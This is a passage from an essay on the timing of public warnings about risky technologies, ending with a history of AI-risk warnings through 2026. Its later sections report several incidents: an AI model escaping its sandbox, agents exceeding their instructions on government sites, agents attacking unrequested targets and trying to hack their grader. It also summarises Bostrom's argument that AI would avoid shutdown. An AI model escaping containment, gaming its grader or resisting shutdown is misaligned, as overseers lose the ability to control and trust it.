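Even so, the gamble was not obviously bad. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the cost of a similar pandemic, a $225 million programme would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 12 percent. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) still maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Sencer was defending a decision he had lost his job over, but the arithmetic supports making the vaccine. The case for injecting 45 million people before a second outbreak was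 much weaker. In a British study published before the campaign began, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms.

### Do fears of new technology simply fade?

Another argument against early warnings is that people have always panicked about new inventions and then calmed down. Grady and Castro call this the "tech panic cycle" in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. At first, only specialists know about a technology, and fear is low. Then campaigners, threatened businesses, journalists and politicians amplify one another's fears. The fears subside once the public has used the technology for a while, and the alarmists then move on to something newer.

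Grady and Castro take their examples from books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides. In the 1920s, after records had brought jazz into people's homes, newspapers blamed it for murder and suicide, and a German physician linked it to tooth decay. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records, and it later lifted the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro conclude that governments should postpone rules aimed at generative AI until the current panic has passed.

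These examples show that widespread alarm is weak evidence of danger. But Grady and Castro chose examples only from creative media, where people mostly feared damage to morals, taste and jobs. When Kansas repealed its cigarette ban in 1927, the American campaign against cigarettes would have looked like a tech panic that had ended. The studies that linked smoking to lung cancer came 23 years later. People get used to harmful products as well as harmless ones, so fading fear does not show that the fear was mistaken.

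Fear also fades after people deal with a danger. The critics' list of 88 needless alarms includes the destruction of the ozone layer, which one book dismissed in 1994, seven years after governments agreed to limit CFCs. The list also includes acid rain, although a 1996 US government assessment found that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests and that the damage might spread if pollution did not fall.

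When a feared harm doesn't appear, we need other evidence to tell whether the warning was false or helped prevent the harm. Swine flu did not spread in the United States, but it also did not spread in countries without mass vaccination, so the American vaccination campaign cannot explain its absence. With CFCs, researchers measured chlorine compounds inside the ozone hole and could see the damage in progress. If people avert a danger before it does measurable damage anywhere, such evidence may never exist.

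### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

A false alarm might also do harm later by leading people to disregard the next warning. The American Council on Science and Health suggests that this happened after a 1989 scare about Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. Later scares drew a weaker response, which the council attributes partly to "public overload". This explanation is a guess, since nobody measured how people would have responded without the Alar scare.

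Weather researchers have better evidence of the cry-wolf effect, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether each one was right. In a laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers use temperature forecasts and advice to decide when to salt icy roads. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms in one condition, and 38 of 56 in another. Volunteers who received the extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made costlier decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. Reducing false alarms below the usual level did not significantly improve compliance.

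About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, though the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004. When an area's share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but the study did not measure whether people had ignored warnings.

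In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. For each extra percentage point in the county's false alarm rate, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 2 percent lower. For a ten-point difference, the odds were about 18 percent lower.

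However, the residents barely seemed to notice the false alarms. Most areas had a false-alarm rate above 50 percent, but nearly two-thirds of the residents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. Their ratings also did not predict what they did. False alarms may affect people in ways they cannot report, or places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less cautious.

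The other survey, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no cry-wolf effect among 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action. Respondents guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false, about half the national figure, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted. They mostly reported feeling relieved and grateful after a false alarm. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow future warnings, but such statements are weak evidence of how people will act.

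Studies of hazard alerts for drivers conflict in the same way. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that false alarms reduced compliance in some simulator studies but not in others.

Together, the studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect exists but is probably modest, even when most warnings are false. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice cause about the same number of deaths, so forecasters could not save lives by issuing fewer warnings and missing more tornadoes.

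We should be cautious about applying this to warnings about technology. Tornado warnings all come from the same agency and prove right or wrong within the hour, whereas warnings about new products come from many people and may take decades to prove right or wrong. The public therefore has less chance to learn that warnings in general are unreliable, and may instead distrust particular people, as it did the anti-smoking surgeon Alton Ochsner.

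The wording of a warning may matter too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano alerts, reports that trust erodes most when people interpret alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Forecasters who are open about their uncertainty can stay credible even when their forecasts are imperfect.

### What waiting can teach

According to the National Academies, the economist Talbot Page proposed a way in 1978 to decide when evidence is good enough to act on. The decision depends on the harm from a missed danger, the cost of a needless control, and the probability of each mistake. In the simplest version, acting is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm that control would prevent, and C is the cost of a needless control. If the harm is nine times the cost, acting is better whenever the chance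 of danger is above 10 percent. A regulator who waits to be 95 percent sure would fail to act on many dangers worth preventing.

Page's rule assumes that people decide only once. But they can also wait for more information, which is attractive when control would be hard to undo. A government can't undo 45 million vaccinations, and a company that closes a factory may never reopen it. Waiting can also allow irreversible harm. For example, CFCs released in the meantime stay in the air for decades.

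Waiting also won't give us better evidence unless someone studies the danger. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that over two decades the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3 percent went to studying possible hazards. A warning therefore makes waiting more useful if it gets researchers to look for a hazard.

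Some harms appear only when people use a technology, which makes waiting less useful still. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, explores this with a model that has two periods. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit b in each period. There is a chance μ that AI also does damage d, which is greater than b. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the damage, and full adoption is certain to reveal it. If they can then abandon AI, the expected value of adopting it fully is

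b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, δ is 0.9, and the chance of damage is 35 percent. The first period has an expected loss of 0.4. But the second is worth 0.585, because people continue only if they have found no damage. The total is positive, so they should adopt at once. Without the chance to learn, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of damage was below 25 percent. With it, the cutoff is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39 percent. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula requires a plus.)

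The conclusion changes if people cannot abandon AI. At a 35 percent chance of damage, they should not adopt it at all. At a 20 percent chance, the best plan is to begin with about 69 percent of full adoption and expand only if no damage appears. Gans contrasts his model with earlier work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which people learn about harms as time passes, for instance from laboratory tests. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period.

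| | People can abandon AI later | People cannot abandon AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only in use | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| Tests can reveal harm before use | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The model gives good reason to favor limited trials, much like Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable. Its weakest assumption for our purposes is that full adoption reveals any damage by the end of the first period. When harm takes decades to appear, as it did with cigarettes, people may no longer be able to abandon the technology by the time they discover the harm. Learning through rapid adoption is much easier to justify when mistakes show up within weeks.

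### A worked example

Suppose the quick-drying varnish from the first section will do 1,000 units of harm if nobody acts. If the chemist warns the public early, there is a 20 percent chance that the government will listen and prevent all of the harm. If the chemist waits for better evidence, the chance that the government will listen rises to 50 percent, but by then it can prevent only half of the harm.

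An early warning alone prevents 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units on average. A late warning alone prevents 0.5 × 500 = 250, so waiting seems better. But the chemist can also warn early and, if the government does not listen, try again later. Suppose the first attempt damages the chemist's reputation, so that the chance of success the second time is 40 percent instead of 50. The two warnings together prevent

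200 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 500 = 360 units.

Two warnings are therefore much better than one, even with a cry-wolf effect. Waiting would be better only if the early warning reduced the later chance of success from 50 percent to below 12.5 percent, since 200 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 500 = 250. None of the tornado studies found an effect nearly that large.

So far the example has assumed that the fumes are harmful. Now suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that they are, and that everyone will know by the time of the later warning. Warning early as well as late prevents an extra 110 units of harm if the fumes are harmful, or 11 units on average. But if the varnish is safe, there is a 20 percent chance that the government will restrict it anyway. If a needless restriction does C units of harm, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.2 × C, or 0.18C. The early warning is worthwhile only if C is below 11/0.18, or about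 61 units.

That limit is low, about 6 percent of the harm the varnish would do if it were dangerous. A permanent ban might easily do more harm than that. A short pause like the one biologists accepted in 1974, perhaps in response to a false alarm, could do much less.

The limit depends much more on the chance that the danger is real than on the loss of credibility. If the early warning did not damage the chemist's reputation, the limit would rise only from 61 to 83 units. If the chance of danger were 58 percent, the share of Mazur's warnings that proved valid, the limit would rise to about 760. A chemist who has only a vague suspicion should therefore ask for something cheap and easy to reverse, while one whose evidence is as good as in Mazur's typical case can reasonably ask for much more.

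## What have public warnings about AI changed so far?

Mathematicians began warning about intelligent machines around 1950, when a computer filled a room and could barely play draughts. Others have repeated the warning at every stage of AI's development since, with requests ranging from more research to a worldwide ban. We can therefore compare warnings about roughly the same danger at very different stages.

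| Warning | What the warners asked for | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Turing (1951), Wiener (1960), Good (1965) | Thought about how to control such machines | Almost nothing for decades |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Research on control, well in advance | Attention and research |
| Open letter, 2015 | Research on safe and useful AI | Research |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Cooperation on safety | Promises |
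| GPT-2, 2019 | Care in releasing models | One company's conduct, for nine months |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the most powerful models | Attention |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk as a global priority | Attention and government research |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans and liability for disasters | A veto, then a weaker law |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe | Attention, and perhaps a bill in Congress |

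Nobody has shown that any of these warnings reduced harm, partly because the worst feared harm has not happened. Their effects on attention, research, conduct and law are easier to trace.

### Before the technology existed

Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, told a Manchester audience in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might act so fast that people would realize too late they had given it the wrong goal. Arthur Samuel, who had written an early draughts program, published a refutation four months later, arguing that a machine can only carry out its programmers' intentions.

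In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it stayed docile. But he also claimed that human survival depended on building it early, and he did not ask anyone to stop.

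*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) traces the later debate about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to Turing, Good and their contemporary John von Neumann. Their ideas lasted, but for decades hardly anyone funded research on controlling such machines. Like the scientists who warned about mirror life in 1992, the three men had no particular experiment to ask anyone to postpone.

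### From a bestseller to GPT-2

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that a highly intelligent machine would try to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. He wanted researchers to work out how to control such a machine before anyone could build one.

The book became a bestseller, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it. Many AI researchers were scornful. One leading researcher, Andrew Ng, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. According to Eden, an American think tank called Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden complained that such attacks treated the debate itself as illegitimate.

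In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and useful. Thousands of people signed it. Elon Musk gave $10 million, and that summer the institute funded 37 research projects. The link between the letter and the research is easy to trace because the institute published the letter and funded the research.

The institute was less successful when it asked for restraint. In 2017 it gathered researchers at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975, and they agreed on 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, both signed. The principles included no penalties and named nothing that signatories had to stop doing. Within about six years, the two men were leading rival efforts to build the most capable models.

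In February 2019 OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk had helped to found, announced GPT-2. This program had learned to write by predicting the next word in text from millions of web pages. OpenAI feared misuse, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in stages while outside researchers looked for misuse and tested ways to detect the program's writing, and it published the full model in November. Two graduate students had already released their own copy in August, so the delay kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

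This was a much weaker restraint than the biologists' moratorium of 1974, because OpenAI could restrict only itself. In 2020 OpenAI kept tighter control of GPT-3 by letting customers use the model only through its servers. This allowed OpenAI to cut off abusers, but the company also had a product to sell, so caution was not its only motive.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months AI was in mass use. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who was among the signatories, had registered a new AI company, xAI, that March.

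In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. That July OpenAI published *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), which urged society to manage the risks of the most capable models "proactively". It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that it is hard to keep models from spreading.

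Public opinion changed quickly. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The two statements came out between the surveys, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, so we can't tell how much of the change, if any, came from the statements.

The influence on the British government is clearer. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth wrote a long newspaper essay calling for a slowdown, and in June the government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce. The taskforce became an institute that tests advanced models. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in Britain that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to any limits.

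Binding rules took longer. The European Union proposed a broad AI law in 2021 and passed it in 2024. Lawmakers added the main duties for the most capable models after ChatGPT appeared. The lag from warning to law is ten years counting from Bostrom's book, but little more than one counting from the pause letter.

In California, the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored a bill, SB 1047. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write safety plans, report safety incidents and be able to shut the model down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed a weaker law that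 kept the safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million. The people who had warned about AI can claim credit for this law, because it grew out of the bill they had drafted.

OpenAI has since published a document explaining how its practices align with the California law and the European code. But OpenAI describes its own older framework as the foundation and says that some of its practices go beyond the law. The law may therefore have changed OpenAI's disclosures more than its practices.

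In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. No government adopted the ban, and the leading AI companies continued development.

### Did the early warnings cry wolf?

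Critics say these warnings were premature and used up the warners' credibility. The journalist Kevin Roose said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that Anthropic's warnings drew accusations of hype and "doomerism".

GPT-2 is the usual example, because newspapers reported that OpenAI thought it too dangerous to release. OpenAI itself warned that people could use such programs to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse, and said it was not sure that withholding the full model was right. By November 2019 it had found no strong evidence of misuse, so the warning was close to a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. But the misuse OpenAI described became common with later models. By the end of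 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 600 unreliable sites filled largely with text written by AI.

The best-known statements of 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement, gave no date for a disaster, so critics can fairly object that their predictions can never be proved false. Some individuals were more specific. In 2023 Hinton expected machines smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2043. That July, Amodei told the US Senate that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with biological weapons. Amodei's forecast of what AI could do was thus roughly on time, but no such attack is known to have happened.

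The charge is stronger against some of the policies that the warners requested. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and it proved largely harmless. People could easily mistake such a proposal for a prediction that every model above the threshold would be dangerous.

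Amodei now makes a similar complaint about the pause letter. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he calls it premature because the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive people. In his view, studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. A six-month halt would have ended long before there was much to study, but the letter also asked laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. In November 2026, Amodei was asking Congress to consider mandatory audits, and an agreement in 2023 would have given Congress something to build on.

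There is little sign that the public has stopped listening to warnings about AI. In June 2025, half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited, almost the same share as two years earlier. A cry-wolf effect among officials is still possible, since nobody has measured their reactions in this way. A sharper test may come by next spring. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei said in September that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. If nothing like that has happened by then, many people will remember his warning as a failed prediction, even though he said only that it could happen.

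### Did the warnings start the race?

Other critics think the warnings helped create the danger by convincing ambitious people that AI was important enough to build. Nuclear physics offers a precedent. In 1939 Leo Szilard helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme.

The early history of the leading companies provides good evidence for this charge. Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference organised by a group worried about AI. The next year, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". In early 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he told Musk in a private email that it was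 almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Altman later credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has given some of the most pessimistic warnings about AI, with helping DeepMind get funding and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

The email is stronger evidence than the public statements, because Altman had less reason to write it for show. It does not prove that fear was the main motive, since he was also proposing a project that could bring its founders fame and power.

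Anthropic's history is more mixed. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their first large funding round was led by Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would be the best way to find medical treatments. He later came to worry about the risks and asked himself "whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the danger depends on the choices of those who build AI. This account is weak evidence of what he thought ten years earlier, because he wrote it in November 2026 as head of Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

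Even without the warnings, someone would have built powerful AI. Google and Baidu were already hiring AI researchers after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind six months before Bostrom's book came out. Google researchers also invented the design behind today's language models. But Google kept its own chatbot from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT, then hurried to release one. The warnings therefore probably made the race start sooner, though nobody knows by how much.

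Whether that made AI more dangerous depends on how careful the new companies are and how much they speed up the others. Suppose a careless company that reaches superintelligence first has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one has a 10 percent chance. If a careful newcomer has an even chance of reaching it first, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But if the extra competition adds five percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk returns to 20 percent.

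### What moved Washington in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump issued an order to preempt or penalise state laws that burdened AI companies, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Six months later he signed an order on checking the most capable models before their release.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was skilled enough at hacking to be a serious security risk. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. An earlier draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

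On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the public lost access to both until July. Two weeks after the controls were imposed, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. It planned a broad launch only after officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

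Mythos's visible capabilities and the government's security interests best explain the June order. When Trump issued his December order, the extinction statement was two and a half years old and the call to ban superintelligence was two months old. Neither had moved his government towards oversight, but Mythos did within weeks. Brennan Center (2026) likewise describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile a dislike of regulation with serious risks to national security. A warning still played a part, because Anthropic announced the danger itself, and unlike Bostrom it had a working model to show.

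Another possible explanation for the export controls is the legal and political fight that the Defense Department had been in with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate but sees little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

### Why the companies asked for limits

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause, in August, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Two accounts of the second pause, in September, both give an incident as the immediate cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents,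 programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. It dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which would put its start several days before the disclosure.

Warnings probably made OpenAI more willing to stop. By 11 September Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to viral warnings from former researchers, as well as to resignations and security incidents. Unlike Turing and Bostrom, people who had worked on the models could describe the danger from experience.

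The next day Amodei published his call to slow down, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. Ball reports that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Politics may have influenced the timing too, since congressional elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

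Critics doubted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

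Public warnings about AI have had a limited effect so far. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for eleven days and that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. These delays are evidence that the warnings were not only for show. But both were short, and Amodei says that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

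On 29 September, at the White House, the companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 30 November they asked for stricter limits. Amodei suggested that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and Altman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Incidents and warnings together had changed the companies' conduct for a few weeks, but Congress had not yet made any of these changes compulsory.

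### The public, Congress and the courts

By the autumn, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly, according to a poll of 2,140 adults reported in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Those who said too fast included 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

The poll took place from 24 to 28 September, less than three weeks after the companies' pleas and just as OpenAI was disclosing its incidents. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) observe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that losing control of AI, "once the stuff of science fiction", had become a more pressing concern. But people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, and many were angry about data centres. Americans had also been uneasy about AI since 2023.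 People probably worried because of their own experience of AI and learned from the warnings which dangers to name.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. The bill's central demand closely resembles the 2025 statement's, so the warning may have shaped its content. But the incidents and the coming election better explain politicians' sudden interest than the warning does.

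Warnings have also become evidence in court. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI business under California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, and they cite statements by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The court has not decided the case, but even if the nonprofits lose, company lawyers now have a reason to advise executives to say less about the dangers in public.

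## What does the record support about pacing warnings on AI?

Facebook took several years to spread from Harvard to most American teenagers, whereas ChatGPT was in mass use within months of its release. People who want to warn about AI therefore have less time to gather evidence than those who warned about earlier technologies, and they disagree about how to use that time. Some would warn as plainly as possible now, while others would prepare proposals for the next shock or tie each warning to something everyone can observe.

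### Where the comparisons mislead

Each new AI model goes through the stages of development again. While millions of people use one model at work, its developer is training the next. A warning about AI in general now comes late, but a warning about an unreleased model can still reach the few companies able to act on it before anyone depends on that model. The biologists of 1974 were in a similar position, except that they had no product to sell.

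AI differs from the older cases in other ways. Its developers warn about it in public, which tobacco and oil companies did not do. Governments want it for military and economic power, so a warning that persuades one government may also make it afraid of falling behind another. No harmless product can replace AI the way cheaper gases replaced the harmful ones in spray cans. The closest substitute is a less capable model, and a company that settles for one may lose its customers.

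Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with four technologies that people often propose as models for governing it.

| Technology | What it shares with AI | Where the comparison misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Military value, high cost of entry, fear of global catastrophe | Inspectors can look for uranium and missiles, but a finished AI model is a file; Hiroshima also showed everyone the danger |
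| The internet | A digital product, developed mainly for civilian use | Its designers saw no threat to human safety, so open sharing seemed harmless |
| Encryption | A digital product, useful to both armies and businesses | The danger was probably smaller, and governments developed it first |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers raised the alarm themselves | The work involves cells and patients, which strict laws already cover; researchers largely agreed on the risks |

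Encryption is the most useful precedent for timing warnings about AI. The US government restricted exports of encryption products but could not stop people from sharing the algorithms and open-source programs. Likewise, a warning about an AI model that anyone can download has to come before its release, because nobody can recall the copies. If a model stays on its developer's servers, a later warning can still work because access can be cut off. In June 2026, for example, export controls cut off Anthropic's customers from two models.

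Genetic engineering shows how a moratorium can fail once the conditions of 1974 no longer hold. In 2015, after the CRISPR technique had made it much easier to alter human embryos, scientists called for a halt to changes that children would inherit. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. Some researchers had known about the project and not stopped it. In 2019 scientists called for a global moratorium, but many leading colleagues said it was unnecessary and unhelpful. By then the field was larger than in 1974, companies had more at stake, and the dispute was partly about ethics, on which agreement is harder to reach than on laboratory safety.

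Vermeer concluded that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, although a frightening incident might change that. Later events fit this fairly well. Nobody paused because of the 2023 pause letter, but the incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to halt some training for eleven days.

Vermeer overstates one difference between the DNA case and AI by classing genetic engineering at the time of Asilomar as having no military use. The Soviet Union was secretly working on engineered germs at the time. The scientists at Asilomar could agree partly because they left weapons off the agenda. People who warn about AI can't do that, because officials will ask about China.

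The nuclear comparison is the most popular of the four. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, develops faster than nuclear technology did, and belongs mostly to private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still show what will not work. For example, many scholars have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most of them also explain why a direct copy would fail. Advanced computer chips, which few companies can make, are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and controlling them helps little once someone has released a trained model.

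### Warn now, because no alarm will ring

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke gradually filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of the eight groups of three real students never reported it, even when it made them cough.

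In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses this experiment to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AI is about to match people at most intellectual tasks. He thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows the others have heard it too. Yudkowsky expects plenty of evidence that AI is nearing that point, but no shared signal that would let people act on it without fear of looking foolish.

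One of his reasons is that even the inventors of a technology often don't realize it is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. A reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, even the last. If breakthroughs arrive like that, experts will feel as far from success just before it happens as they did at the start.

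Yudkowsky also argues that milestones lose their meaning when AI reaches them. People once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Sceptics can say that almost any later achievement was also easier for machines than expected.

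Nuclear history also suggests that it would be risky to leave safety research until powerful AI is nearly ready. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. A leading AI developer could not count on a long head start either.

The essay explains convincingly why the signs are hard to read, but less convincingly why people fail to act. Yudkowsky predicted that, until it was too late, it would never be common knowledge that people could call such AI imminent without looking foolish. Yet by the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading companies were publicly discussing AI that surpasses people, and most Americans thought the technology was developing too fast. Congress had still passed no limits, which suggests that embarrassment was not the main obstacle. A student who leaves a smoky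 room loses a few minutes, but a company that stops training may lose its business, and a government may fear losing a military lead.

Someone who gives a plain warning also has to persuade people who think the danger is much less likely. The Berg letter asked for a short pause in a few experiments, and scientists who doubted the danger could accept that. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a remote prospect has little reason to accept a worldwide ban on it, however clearly the warner explains the danger.

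### Prepare now and wait for an event

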